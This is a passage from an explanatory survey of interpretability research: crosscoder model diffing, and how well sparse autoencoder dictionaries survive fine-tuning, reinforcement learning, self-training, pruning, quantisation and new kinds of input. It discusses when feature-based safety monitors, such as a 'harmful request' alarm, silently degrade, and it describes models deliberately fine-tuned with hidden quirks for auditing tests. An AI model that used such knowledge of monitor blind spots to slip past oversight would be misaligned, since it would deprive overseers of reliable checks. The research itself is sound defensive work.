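$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert)$$

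If only model B uses a concept, $d_i^A$ should shrink to zero. Researchers classify features by relative norm, $\lVert d_i^B\rVert / (\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert)$. This ratio is near 1 for features only B uses, near 0 for features only A uses, and near 0.5 for features both use.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposing directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

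### How the penalty makes shared concepts look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases the weaker of a feature's two directions. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's. With the feature's value fixed at 1 and $\lambda = 2$, the loss for a true length $c$ and a decoder length $d$ is $(c - d)^2 + 2d$, which is lowest at $d = c - 1$, or at $d = 0$ if $c < 1$. The chat direction therefore gets length 3 and the base direction gets length 0. The feature looks new to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept at a quarter of the strength.

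In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If both directions have length 1, the penalty for a shared feature with value $f$ is $f \times (1 + 1) = 2f$. The total penalty for two exclusive features with the same value is $f + f$, also $2f$, so the penalty does not favor the shared version.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best fits each model's activations. For the base model this is

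$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_t \lVert \beta f_t\, d^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

where $t$ runs over tokens. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.25, while the relative norm wrongly suggests that the base model has none of the concept. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's base error and base reconstruction separates the causes: shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

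When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, and most of its chat-only features passed. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on weak directions to shrink. It also limits how many features can be active, so splitting one shared feature in two uses two of those places instead of one.

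The corrected features also matter more to behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms, split them in half by that ranking, and added each half separately to the base model's activations. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, ranking features by norm did not identify the important ones.

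The new features that would interest the company include one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and another that responds to prejudice. The prejudice feature has an activation of 47.9 on a hostile remark about French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. The chat model's representation of bad requests is evidently spread over several features.

BatchTopK does not remove every bias. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary, so shared concepts tend to crowd out exclusive ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. In a toy model with known concepts, this happened when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 concepts but not when it had 4,096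 for 450. They reduced the problem by requiring the models to share a few features and penalizing those less. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites the toy result as evidence that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

### Newer methods for finding small changes

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides a crosscoder's dictionary into features shared by both models and features that can reconstruct only one of them. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts, this design found more of those concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the standard crosscoder found one broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The new design found several narrower ones,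 along with a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. An auditor who can check each candidate will probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer differences.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations so little that ordinary crosscoders spend their capacity on other things. They add a loss for the difference between the two models' activations and let only non-shared features reduce it:

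$$L_\Delta = \lVert (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) - (W^{\text{new}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{old}}_{\text{dec}})\,f_{\text{non-shared}} \rVert^2$$

They also train on replies written by each of the models, since fine-tuning is likely to show up there.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of hinting at the word "gold" without saying it. A method succeeded on a model if one of its three most exclusive features matched the peculiarity and could control it through steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them). The training mix included the fine-tuning data by default, but they report that leaving it out made no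 qualitative difference.

A method built to find differences between models might report some that don't exist, so the researchers also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful but easy to pass, because the copies don't differ. A company's old and new models will differ in thousands of unimportant ways, so comparing a model with a copy trained further on ordinary text would be a harder test.

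An alternative to crosscoders is to continue training the old SAE and look at which features change, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method changes the text and the model separately, then both together, and attributes to fine-tuning only the features that appear when both have changed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a related comparison to find features that changed when a language model learned to process images.

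### Does fine-tuning add concepts or reuse them?

Much of the evidence favours reusing old dictionaries. About 99% of the features in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder were shared, although crosscoders are biased towards finding shared features. Galichin and colleagues found that old dictionaries still describe chat models fairly well, but that different features become active. Minder and colleagues list earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened or reweighted mechanisms the model already had, but they consider the question open.

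Kassem and colleagues provide more direct evidence by steering the base models with the directions they found. One base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. Others started giving harmful advice. The exception was a model trained on seemingly unrelated number sequences to prefer cats. Steering its base model produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

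These results show that the base model's later layers can already turn the direction into the behaviour, but not that its earlier layers ever produce that direction. A model may respond to many directions that it never uses. The false belief about ovens could also be a new combination of old concepts, such as cakes, temperatures and professional advice, and a dictionary might give that combination a single feature.

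The case for new concepts rests mainly on the chat-only features that survived Minder and colleagues' test. As they acknowledge, the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active on different text. For example, if a direction for insults is active only on novels in the base model but also on rude users' messages in the chat model, the crosscoder may create a chat-only feature for those messages. Either cause could also explain the drop in feature similarity that Chopra measured. Reuse of old concepts is therefore the better-supported explanation for most changes, but nobody has ruled out a small number of new ones, which could be enough to matter for safety.

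To investigate a particular case, the company can take the new model's direction for harmful requests and measure the old model's activations along it, on both the same labelled prompts and a large sample of other text. If the direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts in the old model, and the dictionary had no feature for it, the dictionary was incomplete before the update. If the old model used the direction only on other text, fine-tuning has probably given it a new use. If the old model's activations hardly varied along the direction at all, the concept may be new, and no amount of training on those activations would have given the dictionary a feature for it.

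## How much different changes to a model damage a dictionary

Researchers have tested old dictionaries on models changed by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, repeated training on model-written text, and compression. The damage ranges from barely measurable to total failure. A company planning an update can use these results as a rough guide to how closely to check its dictionary afterwards, but only a rough one, because the studies measure damage in different ways and none of their language models has more than about 9 billion parameters.

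### Fine-tuning

How well a dictionary works after fine-tuning varies a lot between models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that the SAE for Gemma-2b, a first-generation Gemma model, got much worse on a version of the model fine-tuned on code, while Mistral-7B's got only slightly worse on a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The two cases differ in both the base model and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. But after chat training, too, Mistral-7B's dictionary still worked fairly well and Gemma-2b's failed completely. Gemma-2b or its SAEs may be unusually fragile.

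Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested instruction tuning in *DLM-Scope* on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on the base model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, and trained another set on the instruction-tuned model with the same settings. They then spliced both sets into the instruction-tuned model.

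At the first five of these layers, the old and new SAEs performed almost identically. At layer 27, the old SAE raised the loss more than the new one did, and the gap was wide when the model was writing replies to instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that base SAEs can be reused at every layer except the deepest. But they tested nothing between layers 23 and 27, so the old SAE could start to do worse than the new one before layer 27.

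Two details make the agreement at the other layers less impressive. The researchers calculated explained variance by dividing the error by the activations' average squared length, without subtracting the mean, so a large component shared by all activations could inflate both scores. Splicing in an SAE also sometimes lowered Dream's loss in early layers, so similar losses there are weak evidence that both dictionaries describe the model equally well.

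For image models, the evidence is worse: after standard fine-tuning, CLIP's old dictionary did worse than a constant guess at the mean.

### Reinforcement learning

SAEPO uses an SAE during reinforcement learning to compare the features active in a model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question. It gives more credit to tokens that resemble those in the correct answers. The method depends on a frozen SAE throughout training, so Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEPO*, 2026) checked whether the SAE still fitted the model at the end.

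The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 21. The SAE was trained on web text and had about 8 features active per token. They trained the model for 250 steps and 64,000 sampled answers with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. They ran the same answers through the model before and after this training, measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, and counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 afterward.

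| Text | Model | Cosine with reconstruction | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | before training | 0.957 | 100% |
| Mathematics | after GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | after GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | before training | 0.952 | 100% |
| Code | after GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | after GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The drop in cosine, which Zhao and colleagues call modest, corresponds to a larger relative rise in error. If a reconstruction has the length that minimizes its error, its squared error is $1 - \cos^2$ times the activation's squared length. On mathematics, the cosine fell from 0.957 to 0.932 under GRPO, so this squared error grew by roughly half, from about 8.4% of the activation's squared length to 13.1%. On code it grew by about a seventh.

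An overlap of 94% to 97% is also easy to reach, because a feature that started firing on different tokens would still count if it stayed common. A feature for something rare in mathematics and code, such as harmful requests, would probably never have been among the top 1,000.

All the trained models in this test used SAEPO, so their reward came partly from the SAE being checked. Ordinary reinforcement learning might preserve its features better or worse. The training also penalised the model for departing from its original predictions, which probably limited the change. Still, the result fits Fixed-SAE Track, where few features changed substantially.

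### Five generations of training on model-written text

As more text on the web comes from language models, developers will increasingly train new models on the output of old ones. Gupte and colleagues studied an extreme version of this, in which each generation of a model learned only from text that the previous generation had written. They followed Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B through five generations:

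1. The current model writes about 5.1 million tokens, each text starting from nothing, with no restriction on unlikely words.
2. The researchers train the model on this text for one pass, which produces the next generation.
3. They train a control model on the same amount of fresh human-written text with the same settings.
4. They run the original SAE, unchanged, on both models.
5. They continue training one copy of the SAE on each model's activations and repeat the tests.

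For Pythia, they tested BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 features at layer 8 of 12. They also tested JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 features each. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For Gemma, they used JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 features at layers 5, 12 and 19.

The models themselves deteriorated badly. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. No company would knowingly release an update this harmful, so the experiment is more like a stress test than a normal series of updates.

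On Pythia, the frozen dictionary's explained variance, squared error and L0 all got steadily worse compared with the control. This happened with every dictionary size and design, and the largest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, the dictionary stayed stable at layer 5, was moderately damaged at layer 12, and got steadily worse at layer 19. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs.

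Continuing to train the SAE removed most of the reconstruction gap on Pythia and nearly all of it on Gemma, even at layer 19. In the researchers' linear model of staleness, the amount by which adaptation narrows the gap is exactly the extra staleness caused by the model-written text. They conclude that the changed activations were still easy to describe with a few features and that the old dictionary had just stopped matching them. Features were harder to repair than reconstruction:

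| Measure | Pythia, frozen SAE | Pythia, adapted SAE | Gemma, frozen SAE | Gemma, adapted SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | worse each generation | mostly repaired | worse each generation, mainly in deep layers | almost fully repaired |
| Probes on the top few features | worse each generation | still worse | clearest damage at layer 12 | mostly repaired |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | mostly worse by generation 5 | not reliably repaired | worse in later generations | partly repaired |
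| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | little or no consistent damage | little or no consistent damage | no clear pattern | no clear pattern |

In Pythia, probes on a single feature lost the most accuracy, while probes on all the features lost little or none, with or without adaptation. The information had spread across more features, so a monitor that relied on one feature could become less accurate even after adaptation had restored the reconstruction score.

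Gemma may have recovered better because it changed less than Pythia, rather than because it is larger. It was trained with a lower learning rate, and its weights were stored in a 16-bit format that can round very small updates away. Its perplexity also rose less, which suggests a smaller change. Some of the difference could also be chance, because each line shows only one run and the error bars cover only repeated adaptation of the SAE.

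All these scores are differences from the control, so a company comparing its new model directly with its old one could see a larger drop. On the other hand, the researchers used no human-written text in the main line. Including some would be more realistic and might do less damage.

### Pruning

Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Neither teaches the model anything, so if an old dictionary does badly on a compressed model, new concepts are unlikely to be the reason.

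Two further studies led by Gupte examine pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the attention and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B using Wanda, which considers both the size of a weight and the usual strength of its input. At layer 12, they compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model.

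In the residual stream, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. For the attention block's output, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%. The gap was wider for the MLP block, at 63.1% and 75.0%, but that comparison is doubtful. The paper lists the pruned model's loss without any SAE as 5.06 in the old SAE's results and 3.13 in the new one's, and the two should be the same because neither measurement involves an SAE.

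The researchers conclude that retraining for each compressed version may be unnecessary. But their new SAE is a poor measure of how much retraining can help. In the residual stream, it reconstructed the activations better than the old SAE but raised the model's loss more, by 0.17 compared with 0.11. A more thoroughly trained SAE might have shown a larger benefit. They also found that setting a quarter of the old SAE's weights to zero left its explained variance in the residual stream at 86.7%. This makes the SAE smaller but doesn't make it fit the pruned model better.

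The method of pruning matters a great deal. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why with a measure called perturbation energy. If pruning changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$, then the layer's output for an input $x$ shifts by $\Delta W x$. The perturbation energy is the average squared length of that shift:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top)$$

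where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ records how strong the inputs are and how they vary together. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and ignores $\Sigma$. Wanda uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which holds the average squared strength of each input. A third method, SparseGPT, approximately minimises the whole expression.

Suppose an output depends on two inputs, and pruning has to remove one of the two weights. The first weight is 0.1, and its input has an average square of 100. The second weight is 0.5, and its input has an average square of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, which gives the output a mean squared error of 0.1² × 100 = 1. Wanda removes the second, which gives an error of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25.

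To connect this shift to the SAE's error, the researchers assume that when the SAE's input moves by some distance, its reconstruction moves at most $L$ times as far. A shift $\delta$ in the activation then raises the error by at most $(1 + L)\lVert\delta\rVert$. The assumption holds for ReLU SAEs but fails for JumpReLU SAEs like those in the Gemma experiments, because their feature activations jump at their thresholds. The formula still suggests which pruning methods are risky, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error for JumpReLU SAEs.

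In the main experiment, the researchers removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with each method and tested a frozen SAE at all 26 layers. Each table cell gives explained variance, then the SCR score.

| Layers | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 89.8%, 0.17 | 84.2%, 0.11 | 87.9%, 0.15 | 87.3%, 0.13 |
| 9–17 | 87.6%, 0.30 | 77.8%, 0.13 | 85.1%, 0.24 | 82.8%, 0.21 |
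| 18–25 | 86.8%, 0.39 | 75.4%, 0.32 | 85.7%, 0.37 | 83.9%, 0.36 |

Magnitude pruning did by far the most damage, as the theory predicts. On Gemma, Wanda did less damage than SparseGPT by both measures at every depth, although the theory predicts that SparseGPT will do the least.

In the middle layers, magnitude pruning cut the SCR score by more than half. A measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved after splicing fell only from 0.989 to 0.964, so an engineer who checked only predictions would have missed most of the problem. Some of the SCR drop may come from damage to the model itself rather than a badly fitting dictionary. The researchers can't separate the two because they trained no SAEs on the pruned models.

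Changes to smaller models seem to damage their dictionaries more. Magnitude pruning reduced explained variance from 94.8% to 55.9% on Pythia-70M, but only from 88.8% to 85.1% on Gemma 2 9B. On Mistral-7B it fell by half a percentage point, from 98.4%. But the Mistral SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.85 with the real activations, which is low for an explained variance of 98%. A few huge activations may be inflating the explained variance, as Delisle and Tan found in other models.

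### Quantisation

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested how individual features change when a model's weights become less precise. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to the nearest allowed value, ran the same text through the original and rounded models, and encoded both sets of activations with one frozen SAE.

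For each feature, Duan correlated its activations in the two models across tokens, and counted the feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. The weight error in the table is the average rounding error relative to the size of the weights.

| Bits per weight | Weight error, Gemma | Features surviving, Gemma | Change in perplexity, Gemma | Features surviving, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
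| 8 | 1.2% | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were only blurred. None of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5 at 6 bits, but more than half did at 4 bits. The survival rates also depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise Pythia's rate at 6 bits from 62% to 80%.

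Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can look fine while features degrade. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features had fallen below the cut-off. That improvement may mean little. Unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer context, and rounding to 6 bits improved perplexity in one test but worsened it in the other. Neither test revealed that half the features had changed noticeably.

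These figures may overstate the damage in released models, because developers often use methods such as GPTQ and AWQ that round more carefully. They could also understate the damage to a feature used as an alarm. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature whose activations all halved would count as surviving, even if it no longer set off the alarm. Duan also left out features active on fewer than one token in a thousand, which removed more than half of Gemma's dictionary. A feature for harmful requests could easily be among those removed.

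Duan then pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions. For Gemma, this meant removing about 16% of the weights, and 39% of its features survived. Pruning and rounding damaged largely the same features, which suggests that some features are fragile whatever the method of compression. The overlap between Gemma's two sets of failed features was 0.79, the highest possible for sets of those sizes, so almost every feature that rounding damaged also failed after pruning.

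### The results side by side

| Change | Model | Result for the old dictionary | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training | Mistral-7B | explained variance 60.9%, against 69.2% for a new SAE | 2024 base-to-chat study |
| Chat training | Gemma v1 2B | complete failure | 2024 base-to-chat study |
| Instruction tuning | Dream-7B | close to a new SAE at five layers, clearly worse at the deepest | Wang and colleagues |
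| Fine-tuning on code | Gemma-2b | much worse | 2024 study of fine-tuned models |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | Mistral-7B | slightly worse | 2024 study of fine-tuned models |
| Standard fine-tuning | CLIP | worse than predicting the mean | 2026 CLIP study |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | 94–97% of the commonest features stay common; error up by about half on mathematics with GRPO | Zhao and colleagues |
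| Five generations of model-written text | Gemma 2 2B | little damage at layer 5, large and growing at layer 19 | Gupte and colleagues |
| Half the weights removed, Wanda | Gemma 2 2B | explained variance falls from 88.1% to 86.3% | Gupte and colleagues |
| Half the weights removed, magnitude | Gemma 2 2B | explained variance falls from 88.1% to 79.3% | Gupte and colleagues |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Gemma 2 2B | 99% of features survive | Duan |
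| Rounding to 4 bits | Gemma 2 2B | 12% of features survive | Duan |

The rows use different scales. Retaining 94% of the most common features is much easier than keeping a correlation above 0.9 on 94% of them, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning damages a dictionary less than rounding to 7 bits does.

The evidence is weakest for the kinds of training that matter most to AI companies. The reinforcement learning test used one small model for 250 steps, and each generation in the self-training experiment saw only about 5 million tokens. Both measured the dictionary's fit on single training runs. None of these studies followed a large commercial model through its full post-training, and none of the compression studies tested a model that had been both fine-tuned and compressed.

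### What predicts the damage

The size of the weight change is a useful guide to the damage when the kind of change stays the same. In Duan's experiment, each bit removed roughly doubled the error in Gemma's weights, and fewer features survived each time. This is cleaner evidence than comparisons between existing chat models because only the size of the rounding error varied.

Across different kinds of change to a model, the size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much it damages the dictionary. For a given number of removed weights, magnitude pruning changes the weights by the smallest possible total amount, yet it did the most damage. The damage depends more on how far the activations move on real text.

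Engineers should measure that movement at the layer whose activations the SAE takes as input. In the 2026 pruning study by Gupte and colleagues, the middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy of their own but the most damage on average across all the study's measures. The researchers think these layers inherit errors from earlier ones, which a check of a single layer's weights would miss.

A layer's depth predicts how much further training will damage its dictionary better than it predicts damage from pruning. Late layers changed most in Gemma's self-training, in Dream's instruction tuning and in the reinforcement learning runs that Du and colleagues followed. With Wanda and SparseGPT pruning, explained variance fell most in the middle layers, but with magnitude pruning it fell most in the late layers. This may be because further training changes some layers more than others, while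 these pruning runs removed half the weights throughout the network.

Damage can also build up over several updates. Each generation of self-training pushed the model further in much the same direction, and the frozen dictionary kept getting worse. A company's updates may be more varied, with one improving code and the next changing how the model refuses requests. Their effects on the activations could partly cancel out or add up, and these experiments don't show which is more likely. Comparing each new model with the one the SAE was trained on, as well as with the previous release, would reveal a build-up that looks harmless at each step.

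In Duan's study, the best predictor of whether a feature survived was its peak activation in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This is probably because rounding adds a similar amount of noise everywhere, which drowns out weak features first. A company could therefore check whether its "harmful request" feature is strong before compressing its model. The pattern may not hold for fine-tuning, because developers can fine-tune a model specifically to change how it uses a strong feature.

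## How much new kinds of input damage a dictionary

A dictionary can stop fitting when the model receives new kinds of input, even if nobody changes the model's weights. For example, a company might open its chat assistant to users in another country, or offer it to chemists as a laboratory tool.

### Why a dictionary learns what is common

A dictionary of limited size mostly learns what was common in its training text. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle and state it precisely. Number the concepts that a model represents from most to least common in the SAE's training text, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which concept $i$ is present. For a dictionary with $m$ features and a model with $M$ concepts, the tail mass is

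$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

This is the combined frequency of the concepts left over if each of the $m$ most common ones gets its own feature. Under the paper's assumptions, a well-trained dictionary has a feature for concept $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the number of features or concepts.

The paper illustrates the idea with a person who has room for only a few words and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" serve this person better than the single word "sidewalktree". The single word would save space, but describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Words for things the person hardly ever sees aren't worth the space.

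The guarantee is weak. If the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $1/m$. Even with $C = 1$, the guarantee then covers only the 100 most common concepts for a dictionary of 10,000 features, and covering the 1,000th would take a million features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of concepts in simulations. The formula shows that the guarantee can be extended to a concept by making the dictionary larger or by training it on text in which the concept is more common.

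Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest a rougher rule. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared once in every $N$ tokens, where $N$ was the number of features in use. A dictionary with 32,768 features in use would therefore have about an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears about once in 33,000 tokens. The rule comes from simple concepts such as cities, animals and chemical elements, so it may not hold for something as varied as a harmful request.

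The 26–59% overlap reported earlier, between SAEs trained on five collections of text, comes from a test of this principle. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and Peng and colleagues counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features that were common in both of the collections being compared were much more likely to be shared. In random pairs of one shared and one unshared feature, the shared one was more common 84–93% of the time, with each feature measured in the collection where it was rarer.

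New text explains only some of the mismatched features. When only the random seed changed, SAEs with 4,096 features shared 87% of them, and SAEs with 32,768 features shared 55%. The overlap between collections may also be inflated, since one of the five contains the other four. Peng and colleagues tested only whole-text embeddings. They suggest testing the residual stream next, which the company's alarm reads token by token.

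### Web text against conversations

The 2024 case study on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, in which an SAE trained on web text reconstructed the refusal direction poorly, also tested whether different training text would help. The researchers trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. They used web text from the Pile for one and a million conversations between people and chatbots for the other, and kept all other settings the same.

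| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web text | web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| web text | conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| conversations | conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| conversations | web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, but neither did drastically worse on the other kind. An engineer who used the web SAE on conversations would see explained variance fall by about 5 points. This drop might look acceptable, because other dictionaries lose far more on unfamiliar material such as Russian or chemistry text.

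The researchers then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each dictionary's top features, much as Galichin and colleagues did. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the activation at the end of each prompt. One feature from the conversation SAE rebuilt the direction better than 32 features from the web SAE.

The top features also differed in meaning. In the conversation SAE, the top two were active at the end of harmful requests and the third at the end of harmless ones. One of the web SAE's top three was also active at the end of harmless instructions, but the other two responded to the end of an assistant's reply and to newlines, often in text about chemistry. The web SAE's closest match to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including single words such as "bomb". The researchers' explanation is that text about harm is fairly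 common on the web but instructions to help with it are rare, which fits the recovery principle.

The web SAE's training data included the model's chat template, because the researchers wrapped each web text as if it were a user's instruction. But conversations have short turns, so the conversation SAE's data probably contained many more prompt endings, where the researchers measured refusal. This may explain some of that SAE's advantage. The amount of text matters less, since an SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of user instructions, without replies, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE.

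To compare the effect of the text with that of the model version, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, one for each kind of text. They tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on conversations did better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so for this task the right text mattered more than the right model version. Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where about two thirds of the extra reconstruction error came from the change of text.

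This result comes from only one small model, with one SAE for each combination and no repeated seeds. The replies in the conversations came from many chatbots instead of Qwen. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs learn more consistent features across seeds when trained on text from the model under study than on text from another model. A dictionary trained on Qwen's own replies might therefore have done better, although consistent features aren't necessarily the right ones.

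### Specialist text

Medical text is a second example. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope at every level of sparsity.

The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and the hair cells of the inner ear. The features that the general SAE used on medical text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". These are only examples, so they don't show how much of either dictionary is medical.

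The size of the gap is uncertain too. The medical collection holds about 50 million tokens, and the researchers trained each SAE on 49 million. Unless they tested on other text, most of the test material was already in the medical SAEs' training data. The largest of these SAEs had about a million features, enough to fit details specific to that collection.

### A concept that changes its appearance

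A concept can also be common in both the old and the new text but look different in each. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether features for answerability carry over between tasks. A question is answerable if the model has the information needed to answer it.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and public SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. They searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They then tested the best features and a dense probe trained on the same examples on four other datasets.

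| Dataset | Typical unanswerable question | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | asks for a fact that the passage does not give | best feature about 80%, dense probe about 90% |
| IDK | asks where an arrest happened when the text gives no place | a few features matched the dense probe |
| BoolQ | asks a yes-or-no question about the wrong passage | features did badly |
| Equations | asks for n × t when t has no value | several features and the dense probe did well |
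| Celebrities | asks the age of a person with an invented name | some features did well, the dense probe did badly |

The dense probe performed better on SQuAD, but neither method was reliable on other datasets. The dense probe's accuracy on those datasets also varied widely when the researchers retrained it on different samples from SQuAD. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, by contrast, dense probes generalized well to new prompts.

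The dictionary did contain useful features for the other tasks. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a single feature with over 80% accuracy. Luck can't explain this, because even on the smallest dataset, with 484 examples, the best of 131,000 meaningless features would reach only about 60%. But these features were often different from the ones the SQuAD search had found. Combining up to five of the SQuAD features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

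A feature that works on one dataset may not represent answerability. A feature for famous names would be enough to sort the celebrity questions, and a feature for symbols without a value would sort the equations. The experiment can't show whether the model has a general concept of answerability that the SAE missed or only these narrower concepts.

Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, but the choice of examples mattered more. Features chosen on BoolQ could transfer much worse, perhaps because its unanswerable questions all come from pairing a question with the wrong passage. A search on such a narrow set can easily find a feature that detects mismatched topics.

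Results for new languages are also mixed. Heindrich and colleagues describe an earlier study of classifiers for text about bioweapons, in which SAE features carried over to other languages in some settings. It also found that differences in format between the SAE's training text and the classifier's could make the results worse.

### Telling three causes apart

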